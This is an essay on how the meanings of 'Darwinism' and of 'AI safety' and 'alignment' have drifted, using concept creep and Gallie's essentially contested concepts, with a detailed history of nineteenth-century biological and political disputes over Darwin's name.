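# "Darwinism" and "AI safety": how a field's name changes meaning, and what that does to its research

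## Background: Darwin's theory, two AI terms and how meanings change

"Darwinism" is a name for the theory of evolution that the English naturalist Charles Darwin published in 1859. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender, coined the name a few months later in a review of Darwin's book. Within a few decades, biologists were using it for theories that Darwin did not hold, and socialists, free-market liberals, militarists, eugenicists and theologians had either adopted the name or had it applied to them by opponents. The terms "AI safety" and "alignment" are much newer. They refer to research on the harm that artificial intelligence might do and how to prevent it, but people who use them already disagree about what they cover.

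All three are labels, meaning names for a theory, a field or a group, and a historian can study them separately from the things people apply them to. Semantic drift, the change over time in what people use a word to mean, is common and usually harmless. Drift in the name of a research field may matter more. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that the boundary of a discipline affects what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's research and which of them the public regards as experts. If they are right, people who argue about what a field's name means can also be arguing about who has influence.

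### Three claims in one book

Darwin makes three claims in the last paragraph of the Introduction to *On the Origin of Species*, though people often speak of his theory as a single thing. Each claim could be true without the one after it. The first is that species are "not immutable", meaning that they change. The second is that the species of one genus, a group of closely similar species, are "lineal descendants" of some other species, usually an extinct one. The third is that natural selection has been "the main but not exclusive means of modification".

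Chancellor and van Wyhe, in *Darwin's Origin of species, first edition (1859)*, count two arguments in the *Origin* because they treat change and shared ancestry as a single argument. Darwin argued for them together, but a person could suppose that whales and horses began separately and that each line has changed a great deal since, which would be evolution without common descent.

The evidence for common descent consists largely of patterns of similarity between species. Very different vertebrates have the same five finger bones, and Darwin explained this by proposing that they inherited the arrangement from one ancestor, whose descendants put it to different uses. The shared bones are evidence for that ancestor regardless of what process modified them.

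Natural selection is Darwin's explanation of how species change. The economist Thomas Malthus had argued that human populations tend to grow faster than their food supply, and Darwin extended this argument to all living things. Organisms produce far more young than can survive. The young differ slightly from one another, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' differences. An individual with a useful difference is therefore somewhat more likely to live long enough to breed, and over many generations that difference becomes common. Darwin defined natural selection as the "preservation of favourable variations and the rejection of injurious variations", and added that it would not affect variations that were neither. He supported his case partly by analogy with pigeon breeders, who had produced a wide range of birds from one wild species by choosing which to breed from. The struggle to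 survive, he argued, could have a similar effect in nature.

The analogy makes it plausible that selection can alter a species, but it doesn't settle whether selection has been the main cause of change in nature. The claim that it has been is the part of the theory that was most Darwin's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Darwin*, he worked out a general theory of descent from common ancestors before he arrived at selection as the mechanism, and this mechanism chiefly separates him from earlier evolutionists such as the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

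A biologist could accept evolution without accepting natural selection as its main cause. In 1936 the British zoologists G. C. Robson and O. W. Richards, who took evolution for granted, allowed that natural selection might be a factor in it. But they thought the positive evidence was so thin that biologists had "no right to assign to it the main causative role in evolution" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Darwinism*). Whether they were Darwinists depends on what the word means, so the answer can change even if their views don't. They were Darwinists if it means belief in common descent, but not if it means belief in selection as the main cause.

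### "AI safety" and "alignment"

In its broadest use, "AI safety" means work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The harms now range from sexual images of children to the loss of human control over advanced systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes both in one research agenda. Narrower definitions cover only catastrophes that future systems might cause, or only unintended harm, which is the definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025).

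"Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that someone intends for it. People who use the word disagree about whose goals these should be (the developer's or humanity's, for example) and about how to test whether the system pursues them.

### How a label comes to mean something else

The psychologist Nick Haslam, who studied the words "bullying" and "trauma", uses the term "concept creep" for the way a word's meaning expands. In horizontal creep, people apply the word to new kinds of thing. "Bullying" once brought to mind what children do to each other in a school yard, and people now also use it for behaviour in offices and on the internet. In vertical creep, people apply the word to milder cases. "Trauma" once required that something terrible had happened to the sufferer, and now includes the effects of terrible things that happened to somebody else. A word can creep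 in both ways, as "bullying" would if people also began to apply it to a single unkind email.

Calling a change in meaning "concept creep" does not imply that the change is bad. An office tyrant may well be a bully, and if so, the wider use of "bullying" is an improvement. Haslam also limits the idea to words connected with harm, because he attributes the creep to a growing sensitivity to harm in the surrounding culture. "Safety" is such a word, and Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that it has crept in both directions. "Darwinism" is not connected with harm, at least in its scientific use, so Haslam's explanation fits its widening poorly, however closely that widening resembles the widening of "bullying".

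A word's meaning can also narrow. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1982 that "Darwinism" should be "restricted to the body of thought allied with Darwin's own theory of mechanism". Desmond, Ariew and colleagues (2023) quote Gould in *The Varieties of Darwinism* and disagree with him. They call his a thin conception of Darwinism, limited to the scientific theory, and defend a thick conception in which ethical and political content is part of what the word means. A proposal to narrow a word does not by itself change how people use it. Some science educators have gone further than Gould and asked people to stop using the word as a name for the theory. Biologists have largely dropped it from their research, but other people still use it.

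Opponents can also extend a label to new people. Bannister (1988) argues in *Social Darwinism* that critics on the left attached that phrase to defenders of free markets, and that reformers later attached it to one another. "Bullying" spread from the school yard to the office because speakers saw a likeness between the two, but the new targets of "social Darwinism" might have little in common beyond the speaker's dislike of their politics. "Methodist" and "muckraker" also began as insults, and their targets adopted them, but by Bannister's account almost nobody wanted to be a social Darwinist.

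### Contest or confusion

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought people could argue over a word for decades without being muddled or using it to cover a conflict of interests. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes a class of concepts whose proper use involves "endless disputes about their proper uses on the part of their users". He held that no argument can settle these disputes, even though the parties sustain them with perfectly respectable arguments and evidence. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion.

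He explained the idea with an imaginary sport, something like skittles. Play never stops, there are no points or judges, and the champions are the side that plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, another in swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their own side "the champions" and try to win over the undecided. They can give good reasons, but they have no agreed rule that ranks speed above direction, because that ranking is what they are arguing about.

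Gallie drew five conditions from this. The word must credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. The standard for achieving it must be open to revision as circumstances change, in ways nobody can predict. And each party must know that others dispute its use of the word, and have some understanding of the others' criteria. Democracy fits these conditions fairly well. One person cares most about a majority's power to remove its government, another about every citizen's equal chance to hold office, and a third about citizens' steady participation in public life.

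Gallie added two conditions to meet the objection that the first five also admit mere confusion, where people use one word for two concepts and have nothing left to dispute once the concepts are distinguished. If one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, they may be playing different games, and only the shared word "champions" makes them rivals. The first added condition is that all the parties trace their use of the word to an original exemplar whose authority they accept, such as an early team whose play they all admire, or the long tradition of revolts and reforms to which democrats appeal. The second is that it must be plausible that their rivalry keeps up or improves on what the exemplar achieved. Gallie admitted that the rivalry could instead wreck the activity or do more harm than good.

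A biologist may use "Darwinism" for natural selection while a pamphleteer uses it for ruthless competition in business. On the thin conception, they are talking about different things and need only say so, but on the thick conception they may both be drawing on the same book and disputing what it implies. Whether their disagreement is a contest or a confusion therefore depends partly on what we count as part of the word's meaning, which Gallie's conditions don't settle. "Social Darwinism" is an easier case because it fails Gallie's first condition, since hardly anyone regards it as an achievement. With "AI safety", the doubtful condition is the shared exemplar. Nearly everyone values safety, but it is not clear what original exemplar a team trying to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice would share with a team trying to prevent human extinction.

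A looser category than Gallie's is also useful. A contested term is any word whose users disagree about its proper meaning and have something to gain from the outcome, whether or not the word has an exemplar.

### Searching for the word or for the idea

A historian can trace such a term in two ways, which can yield very different histories. One is to search an archive for the word and work out from context what each writer meant. The other is to fix a meaning first and then look for people whose views fit it, whether or not they used the word. The economist Hodgson (2024), in *Social Darwinism Revisited*, regards both as legitimate. He searched for the word because critics applied the label "social Darwinism" to others, and there was no self-declared school whose writings he could consult.

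He objects to relying on the second method alone. A historian using it lists traits, perhaps nationalism, individualism, racism and eugenics, and looks for writers who had them. In a century and a half of print there are bound to be some. The historian then calls these writers social Darwinists and cites them as evidence that social Darwinism existed and had those traits. Another historian with a different list would find different writers, and the method offers no way to tell which historian is right.

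Whether Adolf Hitler counts as a social Darwinist depends on which beliefs the definition lists. The historian Mike Hawkins wrote in 1997 that Hitler consistently held to the premises of social Darwinism. Hodgson replies that *Mein Kampf* mentions neither Darwin nor evolution, and that Hitler did not believe humans had evolved from apes. These points don't necessarily count against Hawkins's claim, because he holds that a person can be a social Darwinist without following Darwin closely or acknowledging him at all. In 2021 Jeffrey O'Connell and Michael Ruse added a requirement that a social Darwinist must believe in human evolution from primates. Under their definition Hitler is not a social Darwinist, although some other leading Nazis still are.

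The word "liberalism" raises the same problem. Friedrich Hayek and other twentieth-century economists described a "classical liberalism" of free markets and minimal government. They identified earlier thinkers who fit that description, including Adam Smith, but paid less attention to what Smith wrote about sympathy and justice. The historian Helena Rosenblatt instead looked up who had first called themselves liberals and found people who stressed duties as well as rights. She also found that most nineteenth-century liberals had no objection in principle to government intervention.

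Bannister counted as social Darwinists only those who used Darwin's name or recognisably Darwinian phrases when discussing social policy. A colleague told him that he had defined the subject so that "no one counts". Other scholars had meanwhile stretched the definition to cover a much wider range of attempts to draw social lessons from nature, and Bannister thought this made almost everyone a social Darwinist.

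Still, there is a real argument for searching for an idea, because people absorb ideas without their names. Richard Hofstadter, whose 1944 book made "social Darwinism" a standard topic for American historians, read an early draft of Bannister's argument and replied that intellectual history "proceeds by more gross distinctions than you are aware of". A word search will miss a writer who took a great deal from Darwin and never mentioned it, so it is rather poor evidence of who influenced whom, though it is good evidence of what people meant by a word. The results also depend on which archive is searched. Hodgson's first search covered only journals in English, and when he repeated it two decades later with other languages included, most of the early uses were in those languages.

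When a label's meaning has drifted, we have to start with the first kind of evidence. In *Defining Darwinism*, Bowler (2025) warns how easily historians "read our modern understanding back" into earlier debates. He notes that the first Darwinians tied evolution to progress more readily than people do now, and that many of them accepted other mechanisms alongside selection. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research on algorithmic bias and privacy as AI safety, though they acknowledge that safety researchers often treat such work as marginal or outside the field. They reasonably argue that this is the best concept for people to adopt, but a historian who used it to count the safety researchers of 2016 would include people who did not think of themselves as working on safety.

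## "Darwinism" among biologists, 1860 to 1942

Huxley's review of Darwin's book, also titled *The Origin of Species*, appeared in the Westminster Review in April 1860. He was friendly to Darwin but used the new word "Darwinism" when expressing a doubt. Huxley wrote that Darwin had improved on his rivals as Copernicus had improved on Ptolemy. But Copernicus had thought that the planets moved in circles, and Kepler later had to correct him. "What if the orbit of Darwinism should be a little too circular?" Huxley asked. He then wondered whether natural selection might leave some facts about species unexplained. "Darwinism" here must mean the theory of selection, because such facts would not threaten common descent.

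Huxley's main reservation was that no breeder had ever used selection to produce a group that was even slightly infertile with its parent stock. Breeders had often produced races that looked as different as wild species do, but separate species are also more or less infertile with each other. Huxley expected a skilful experimenter to produce such infertility within a few years. Until then, he considered Darwin's view an extremely probable hypothesis but not yet a proven theory.

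Huxley also thought that Darwin was wrong to insist that nature never makes jumps. In 1791 a ewe in Massachusetts bore a lamb with a long body and short, bandy legs, and a Maltese couple with ordinary hands and feet had a son with six fingers on each hand and six toes on each foot. Both traits appeared fully formed in a single generation, and the son passed his on to some of his children and grandchildren. If new species could begin in this way, selection would play a smaller role than Darwin supposed. Darwin noticed how little Huxley cared for natural selection. According to Clark University's *Darwin's Bulldog*, after attending one of Huxley's lectures he complained that Huxley "gave no just idea of natural selection".

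### From battle cry to theory

The word soon came to mean much more than a hypothesis about breeding. The historian James Moore, in *Darwinism Gone to Seed*, describes Huxley telling popular audiences in the 1860s that it was "either Darwinism or nothing", meaning a broad outlook in which living things have natural causes and special creation has no place in science. The slogan won more opponents than supporters, and Huxley backed away from it when he saw partisans exploiting what he regarded as science. By Moore's account, Darwin intervened in the 1870s, with some help from the Catholic anatomist St George Mivart, and "Darwinism" came to mean evolution by natural selection, without any metaphysics or politics.

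Hesketh (2022), in *Darwin and the Darwinian Revolution*, reports Jamie Freestone's view that Huxley and the botanist Joseph Hooker wanted this narrower meaning of "Darwinism" because it protected them from the charge of materialism. It also allowed later writers to treat political quarrels among Darwinians as evidence that Darwin's principles were politically neutral. Keeping politics out of a definition can therefore be a political move, which is one reason to be wary of treating the narrow meaning as the original and everything else as a later addition.

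Moore tells this story in two paragraphs of a book review, and the history was probably messier. Some people narrowed the word's meaning in the 1870s, but many others kept using it as before. When Darwin extended his theory to the human mind and morality in *The Descent of Man* (1871), many liberal Anglicans who had supported the *Origin* turned against him. Piers Hale, whose research Hesketh summarises, found that some of these critics went on calling themselves Darwinists. In 1874 the American theologian Charles Hodge still defined Darwinism by its denial of design in nature.

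The narrow sense was also older than the 1870s. *What Darwinism? (2014)*, a collection of historical definitions, includes two early protests in German. In an 1865 footnote, the botanist Carl Nägeli wrote that Darwinism was the "utilitarian theory" that the parts of an organism exist because they are useful to it or were useful to its ancestors. He complained that people often used the word for the idea that species arise from one another by the slow formation of races. Others had proposed that idea long before Darwin, and in Nägeli's view, crediting Darwin with it instead of with selection would misjudge his importance and "belittle his fame".

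The zoologist Ernst Haeckel made the same complaint in 1866. He argued that the theory of selection deserved Darwin's name because Darwin was its author, but that the theory of descent was Lamarck's and could be called "Lamarckism". He proposed "Cuvierism", after the French anatomist Georges Cuvier, for the belief that species are fixed and separately created.

Both men were arguing about credit. They thought a theory should be named after someone only if he had originated it, which is a reasonable rule, although few speakers seem to have followed it. Both describe the usage they disliked as common, so their complaints are also good evidence for it. Within six years of Huxley's review, German naturalists already used the word in both a strict sense and a loose one.

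### Wallace, Romanes and "pure Darwinism"

Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, wrote in the preface to *Darwinism* (1889) that naturalists now universally accepted descent with modification, and that the remaining objections concerned only how species change. By then, biologists who disagreed about the word "Darwinism" mostly disagreed about how much of evolution selection could explain.

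Darwin had left room for this disagreement in 1859, when he called selection the main but not the exclusive cause of change. In the last edition of the *Origin* he added that the inherited effects of use and disuse had helped "in an important manner". A blacksmith's arms grow strong with hammering, and on this view his children might inherit slightly stronger arms. Darwin also complained in that edition of "steady misrepresentation" by people who said he attributed everything to selection.

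Wallace had rejected the inheritance of acquired characters since 1858. He argued that giraffes got long necks through selection, not stretching. Those with longer necks than their companions could reach more food, so they outlived the others when food was scarce. Shortly after Darwin's death in 1882, the German biologist August Weismann began to publish a theory of heredity that also ruled out the inheritance of acquired characters. He held that offspring develop from a special substance in the reproductive cells, the germ-plasm, and that changes in the rest of a parent's body do not affect it. A blacksmith's descendants would therefore not inherit stronger arms, even after a thousand generations of hammering. Selection would have to produce every adaptation from inborn differences, a doctrine that Weismann's followers called "pure Darwinism".

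Wallace claimed the same phrase for his book *Darwinism*. He said he was taking up "Darwin's earlier position", from which Darwin had "somewhat receded" in later editions because of criticisms that Wallace considered unsound. Wallace also rejected Darwin's theory that male birds had acquired their ornaments because females preferred ornamented mates. He considered this rejection purely Darwinian because it left more for natural selection to explain, and he called the power of natural selection "pre-eminently the Darwinian doctrine".

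The biologist George Romanes replied that August in *Mr. Wallace on Darwinism*, published in the Contemporary Review. He pointed out that the only bitter sentence in Darwin's writings was the one about misrepresentation, and that it was aimed at people who attributed this doctrine to him. Romanes therefore considered "pure Darwinism" a misnomer and "pure Wallaceism" the correct name. He would keep to Darwinism as Darwin's "matured judgment" had left it.

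This is close to what Gallie meant by a contest over an exemplar. Both men accepted Darwin's authority, but Wallace appealed to the first edition of the *Origin*, from 1859, and Romanes to the last. Darwin's texts support Romanes better, because even in 1859 Darwin had said that selection was not the exclusive means of modification. Wallace quoted that phrase with approval. Romanes answered that the only real exception Wallace allowed was the human mind, which Wallace thought selection could not have produced. Darwin, Romanes said, had certainly not intended the phrase to cover that.

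Most of the Contemporary Review article is about biology. Wallace had argued that even if animals did inherit the effects of use, selection would produce the same changes faster and swamp those effects. Romanes replied first that selection alone can only build up a difference that decides whether an animal lives or dies, and that many slight improvements would not do that. He took his second answer from the philosopher Herbert Spencer. For an antelope to evolve into a giraffe, it needs taller forequarters and lower hindquarters, with thousands of matching changes in its muscles and other tissues, and Spencer thought each of these useless without the rest. The inherited effects of use would supply them together, but selection could not act on them until they all appeared by chance in one animal.

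Wallace replied that breeders had often produced such combinations. Romanes objected that a breeder can keep an animal that has only half of the combination and mate it with one that has the other half, because neither animal needs both halves to survive. In nature, he thought, an animal with half of a useful combination has no advantage.

Wallace had suggested that bright ornamental colours come with good health, so natural selection would favour them anyway. Romanes conceded that this might explain brightness but did not see how it could explain a peacock's tail, which is elaborately patterned, is heavy enough to endanger the bird, and is raised in courtship rather than battle.

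Later biologists agree with Wallace that a blacksmith's children do not inherit the effects of his exercise, and with Darwin and Romanes that females' preferences have shaped the ornaments of males. These findings do not settle who was entitled to the word "Darwinism" in 1889. Romanes treated that as a separate question, and allowed that Wallace's views might "eventually prove to be right" even though they were not Darwin's.

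Romanes had a stake in how Darwinism was defined. He had proposed his own hypothesis, "physiological selection", to explain how varieties become infertile with one another, and Wallace criticised it in the book. A biologist who suggested a new cause was continuing Darwin's work if Darwinism allowed causes besides natural selection, but departing from it on Wallace's definition. Wallace's use of the word also meant that he got less credit for his own views. Romanes thought that not one reader in a hundred would guess from the book that its author had defended these views almost alone for more than twenty-five years.

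Reviewers of Wallace's book disagreed about whose theory it presented. The Saturday Review's *Darwinism* compared the word's history to a parlour game in which players whisper a story round a circle until it is unrecognisable, and welcomed the book as a faithful account of what Darwin had meant. The publisher put this praise in an advertisement. C. C. Coe quoted it at the start of The Universal Review's *Darwinism and Neo-Darwinism*, then denied that there was any single theory for Wallace to be faithful to.

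Coe found two theories in Darwin's writings. In the strict version, useful variations are slight and rare. Selection preserves only the best individuals and destroys the rest, so the best breed with one another. In the looser version, selection removes only the worst, and variations may be large. Coe thought Darwin's argument needed the strict version, because improved animals that bred with ordinary ones would lose their improvement within a few generations. But many deaths in nature are accidents. A late frost, for example, kills a golden eagle's eggs whether or not they would have hatched into superior eagles. Darwin knew this, and Coe believed it led him towards the looser version. If so, people could quote Darwin accurately and still disagree about what Darwinism was.

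### Who coined "neo-Darwinism"?

Adding the prefix "neo-" to "Darwinism" could have removed the confusion by giving Wallace and Weismann a label of their own. Most sources credit the term to Romanes, with dates that range from 1883 to 1896. *What Darwinism?* checked two of the publications usually cited, a letter of 1883 and the review of 1889, and found the term in neither, though Romanes did use it in a book of 1897. The earliest use it found is in *Unconscious Memory* (1880) by the novelist Samuel Butler, who disliked natural selection. The Wallace Fund, a website about Wallace, also credits Butler, and gives the usual date for Romanes as 1888, eight years after Butler's book.

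It is less clear what Butler meant. The Wallace Fund thinks he meant Darwinism without the inheritance of acquired characters, and notes that he cited Wallace's 1858 essay as an example. *What Darwinism?* finds him less consistent. Butler sometimes called Charles Darwin a neo-Darwinian too, and he used plain "Darwinism" for the ideas of Darwin's grandfather, the poet and physician Erasmus Darwin, who had written about evolution long before. This use had some precedent, as Moore mentions a clergyman who attacked Erasmus's "Darwinism" in 1856. So at least sometimes, Butler's "neo-" seems to distinguish Charles Darwin from Erasmus, whereas later writers used it to distinguish Weismann and Wallace from Charles.

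Butler has the best claim to the word "neo-Darwinism". Its present meaning was in circulation by the time of Coe's review, and in 1894 the American botanist Liberty Hyde Bailey defined it as the view that variation has an internal or sexual origin and that offspring do not inherit acquired characters. Weismann's opponents also called him an "ultra-Darwinist". He answered that nobody can know in advance how far a principle will reach, that somebody had to try it, and that having done so was either his crime or his merit.

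### The eclipse and the modern synthesis

Weismann did not persuade most of his colleagues. Hardly any biologist still doubted evolution, but scientists late in the century questioned selection "even more fiercely than in the 1860s", according to Bowler (2009). *Darwinism and Victorian Values* (Bowler, 1992) attributes part of this to what evolutionists were working on. Their busiest field was reconstructing the tree of life from anatomy and fossils. Anatomists could work out which groups shared an ancestor without knowing what had made the groups change, so they had little use for selection.

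Biologists also had other mechanisms to choose from. Lamarckism had once been a radical's theory, but conservatives now liked it because it seemed less materialistic than selection. According to the theory of orthogenesis, a group evolves along a fixed course whether or not the changes are useful. The American palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt thought he saw this in the fossils of ammonites, extinct sea creatures with coiled shells. He believed the whole group had grown, matured and become senile like a single animal, and had produced bizarre and useless shapes before it died out. If a group ages on its own schedule, selection among its members can hardly direct its evolution.

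Natural selection regained support in the 1920s and 1930s, when biologists combined it with Mendelian genetics, which treats heredity as the transmission of separate units, or genes. This removed the difficulty about interbreeding that had troubled Coe. A gene passes intact from parent to offspring, so a useful variant survives when its bearer mates with an ordinary animal, and even a small advantage can make it common over many generations. The British geneticist R. A. Fisher set out the mathematics in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). In 1942 the biologist Julian Huxley, a grandson of T. H. Huxley, gave the combined theory its usual name in *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis*. The book also popularised the phrase "the eclipse of Darwinism" for the decades when selection had been out of favour.

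The phrase "eclipse of Darwinism" makes sense only if "Darwinism" means selection. The public used the word for evolution in general, which had not been eclipsed. "Eclipse" also implies that the same theory returned, but the one that emerged in the 1930s was somewhat different. It added genes, which Darwin knew nothing about, and dropped the inherited effects of use, which he had considered important. Bowler says that the synthesis "created modern Darwinism". The Wallace Fund thinks "Wallaceism" would be a better name for the result, and it is right that Wallace, like the synthesis, rejected the inheritance of acquired characters. But his exemption of the human mind from selection and his rejection of female choice did not survive either.

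Biologists may have put Darwin's name on the new theory because selection was his most original idea and had turned out to be right. Hesketh offers another explanation, drawing on the historian Vassiliki Betty Smocovitis, who argues that the biologists of the synthesis united their separate disciplines partly by telling a shared history. Fisher had already done something similar in 1930. Admirers of Darwin usually said little about selection at the time, but Fisher included a long historical narrative that presented the discovery of selection as the founding event of a science. Julian Huxley's story of an eclipse later made doubts about selection look like a temporary lapse.

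These explanations are compatible, and the French case suggests that the second is at least partly right. The zoologists Albert Vandel and Pierre-Paul Grassé promoted what they called the "true" synthesis, which drew on Lamarck and the philosopher Henri Bergson and was openly anti-Darwinian. In their history of the subject, Darwin had held evolutionary thought back. It is harder to show that either history changed what biologists later discovered. Hesketh believes that such histories shaped later research, but the case for selection rested on genetics and would have been just as strong under another name.

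### Did the word have a settled meaning?

In *Darwinism To-day* (1907), the American zoologist Vernon Kellogg wrote that biologists had applied the name "Darwinism" "pretty consistently" to the theories that were practically original with Darwin and that explained descent mechanically, above all natural selection. *What Darwinism?* quotes Kellogg and comes to much the same view. It reports that the scientists it quotes were more united than expected in taking Darwinism to mean the explanation of adaptation by natural selection. They disputed whether selection was the main cause of evolution or the only one.

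These definitions are good evidence that "Darwinism" had a technical sense for decades. Nägeli in 1865, Bailey in 1894 and Kellogg in 1907 would have understood one another without much trouble. The definitions are weaker evidence of how most biologists used the word. People tend to define a word when others are misusing it, so a collection of definitions will over-represent purists. Nägeli and Haeckel defined "Darwinism" because they kept hearing it used for something else.

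In 1909 the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan wrote that Darwinism meant evolution to the public, while to the zoologist it meant "more especially" evolution by natural selection, "yet also many other things". He ended by using the word in a sense of his own, praising "this spirit of Darwinism, not its formula", by which he meant Darwin's careful study of facts and his independence from schools of thought. A biologist could be a Darwinian in that sense and reject natural selection altogether.

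Morgan accused the neo-Darwinians of imagining a use for an organ and thinking they had explained its origin, and of regarding critical study of selection as heresy. Romanes had similarly complained in 1897 that some neo-Darwinians called any supplement to selection "Darwinian heresy". If these complaints were fair, the label was affecting how biologists judged one another's research. But both men were describing their opponents, so we would want examples of good work that suffered before relying on their complaints.

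The best evidence that "Darwinism" had no settled meaning is that some biologists called themselves Darwinians but doubted natural selection. T. H. Huxley is the obvious example. According to Bowler, he regarded selection as an interesting suggestion and preferred to think that built-in variations pushed a species in a fixed direction. In *On the Reception of the Origin of Species* (1887) he still left it open whether selection had the "full potency" that others claimed for it. Bowler thinks Huxley accepted the name because the *Origin* symbolized a campaign he cared about, which aimed to give science the authority that religion had held. The campaign went well, and its supporters obtained influential scientific posts. The label may therefore have helped to decide who ran British science, by marking membership in a group that did not require belief in selection.

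Moore's statement that Huxley came to shun the word "Darwinism" is hard to reconcile with this, unless Huxley avoided it only as the name of a doctrine and still let people call him a Darwinian.

Bowler calls early Darwinism a "broad church", with room for people like Huxley. But he also judges Huxley by the modern meaning and concludes that he was "certainly not a very good Darwinian", and elsewhere he has called the episode a "Non-Darwinian Revolution". Hesketh objects that nobody at the time had a category of "non-Darwinian" evolutionists in which to place Huxley. He adds that Darwin's own system contained much that Bowler counts as non-Darwinian, including a theory of inheritance that looks decidedly Lamarckian.

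Bowler's main finding, that few Victorian biologists thought selection was the chief cause of evolution, still holds whatever we call them. Hesketh is right that we should not deny people a name they used for themselves, but he may go too far in treating the narrow standard as a modern invention. Haeckel had stated it in 1866, and by that standard Huxley accepted "Lamarckism" and had doubts about Darwinism. Haeckel and Nägeli were defining a doctrine, not proposing to exclude anyone from Darwin's supporters. People used "Darwinian" much more loosely than the purists used "Darwinism", and sometimes the same person was strict with one word and loose with the other. Romanes spent fourteen pages on Wallace's departures from Darwin, then called Wallace's book one of the most interesting "in the whole range of Darwinian literature".

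## Political and religious uses of Darwin's name

In *Back to Methuselah* (1921), the playwright Bernard Shaw wrote that Darwin "had the luck to please everybody who had an axe to grind". In the preface he named four groups that had welcomed Darwinism: militarists, humanitarians, socialists and capitalists. Shaw had an agenda too. He believed that living things evolve by wanting and trying, which was how he understood Lamarck, and he blamed "Neo-Darwinism in politics" for the First World War. But we can check his list against people who did invoke Darwin. Each of them had to choose part of the theory and add something to it, and they often chose a different part from the one Shaw had in mind.

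### Socialists and capitalists

Shaw thought socialists liked Darwin's emphasis on the environment. The reformer Robert Owen had argued that criminals and drunkards were victims of their circumstances, and Darwin seemed to show that circumstances could alter a whole species. This misreads natural selection, in which a harsh environment alters a species by killing some members before they breed. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that a slum will turn a healthy child into a criminal.

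Karl Marx wrote in a January 1861 letter to Ferdinand Lassalle, another German socialist, that Darwin's book served him as "a basis in natural science for the class struggle". He also credited Darwin with a death-blow to teleology, the explanation of natural things by the purposes they serve. Marx picked out competition and the absence of design from Darwin's theory, and added classes himself. The struggle Darwin described is largely between individuals, and the winners are those that leave more offspring. In Marx's history whole classes struggle for control of production, and Darwin's theory does not predict which will win.

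Marx did not get these views from Darwin. Gerratana points out in *Marx and Darwin* that Marx already took animal evolution for granted in an 1857 draft, where he compared using the modern economy to understand past ones to using human anatomy to understand an ape's. In another translation of the letter to Lassalle, Marx writes that Darwin's work "suits my purpose", which is close to what Shaw meant about axes.

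Marx had second thoughts within eighteen months. In a letter to Friedrich Engels of June 18, 1862, he was amused that Darwin claimed to apply Malthus to plants and animals, because Malthus's argument depended on a contrast between human beings, who multiply geometrically, and the plants and animals they eat. He also remarked that Darwin had rediscovered English society among the beasts, including its competition and division of labour.

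Engels developed this joke into an argument in an 1875 letter to the Russian socialist Lavrov. He wrote that Darwin had carried the economists' theory of competition over from society to nature, and that "bourgeois Darwinists" then carried it back to society and declared it an eternal law. Darwin could still be right about animals, but carrying the idea of competition back to society teaches us nothing new about economics. The objection also counts against Marx's remark of 1861, because if Darwin's idea of struggle came from English society, it was hardly an independent basis for a theory of class struggle.

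Engels thought that the laws of animal life could not apply to people, because animals at most gather what they need, while people produce it. He still used the phrase "struggle for existence". He argued that capitalism already produced more than it could sell, so the only such struggle left was for the workers to take control of production.

Shaw explained the capitalists' enthusiasm in much the same way as Engels. Economists had been recommending unrestrained competition long before Darwin published, so businessmen found his theory familiar. Bowler agrees that advocates of free enterprise attached themselves to Darwin's cause, but he thinks most of them really held Herbert Spencer's theory, in which struggle makes individuals exert themselves and their offspring inherit the resulting improvement. Many Protestants outside the Church of England could accept this version too. They already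 believed that God rewards thrift and initiative in the next world, and Spencer's theory allowed them to expect natural rewards for the same qualities during their lives.

### Humanitarians and anarchists

Shaw wrote that humanitarians liked common descent because, if people and animals are relatives, killing an animal is murder in the same sense as killing a man. Common descent alone doesn't justify that conclusion, which also requires the moral premise that we owe something to relatives as distant as a flea. Shaw found the idea of kinship with animals inspiring, but he said he had worked it out without Darwin, before he was ten, from knowing the family dog and parrot.

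In *Mutual Aid* (1902), the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin emphasized cooperation. As a young man he travelled in eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria, where he looked eagerly for the bitter competition within each species that most Darwinists described, but did not find it. Snowstorms, late frosts and floods killed so many animals that the region had too few rather than too many. Where animals were plentiful, he saw them helping one another. On the river Amur, he watched tens of thousands of fallow deer gather from an immense territory to cross together ahead of the snow. In 1883 he came across a lecture by the zoologist Kessler, who held that mutual aid contributes more than mutual struggle to the evolution of a species, and he spent years collecting evidence for this idea.

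Kropotkin regarded this as a development of what Darwin had written in *The Descent of Man*, and he carefully distinguished Darwin from the Darwinists. When he proposed to answer Huxley's 1888 essay on the struggle for existence, the naturalist Bates told him that his view was "true Darwinism" and promised him a letter to publish. Bates died before the articles were complete, so we have only Kropotkin's word for this. The Japanese anarchist Osugi, in *Mutual Aid in the Animal Kingdom*, recommended Kropotkin's book as "a correct answer or supplement to Darwinism", which places it at least partly outside Darwinism.

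Some of Kropotkin's case fits natural selection well. Horses form a ring when wolves attack, and a horse that joins the ring may be more likely to survive than one that runs. His argument about famine fits less well. He thought hard times could not improve a species because they left the survivors weak and sickly. But if Weismann was right about heredity, the survivors' young would not inherit the effects of hunger, only the traits that had helped their parents survive it.

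Kropotkin's main addition was a history of human institutions, from clans and village communities to the free cities of the Middle Ages, in which mutual aid is an inherited instinct that still holds society together. He admitted that the book was one-sided, but wrote that people had heard so much about pitiless struggle that someone first had to set out the facts on the other side.

### Eugenicists and militarists

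Shaw's four groups do not include the eugenicists, who wanted to improve human populations by controlling who has children. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin and the founder of the movement, emphasised inheritance and selection. He credited Darwin with freeing him from old-fashioned arguments from design. According to Desmond and colleagues, he saw at once that this opened the way to reorganising society.

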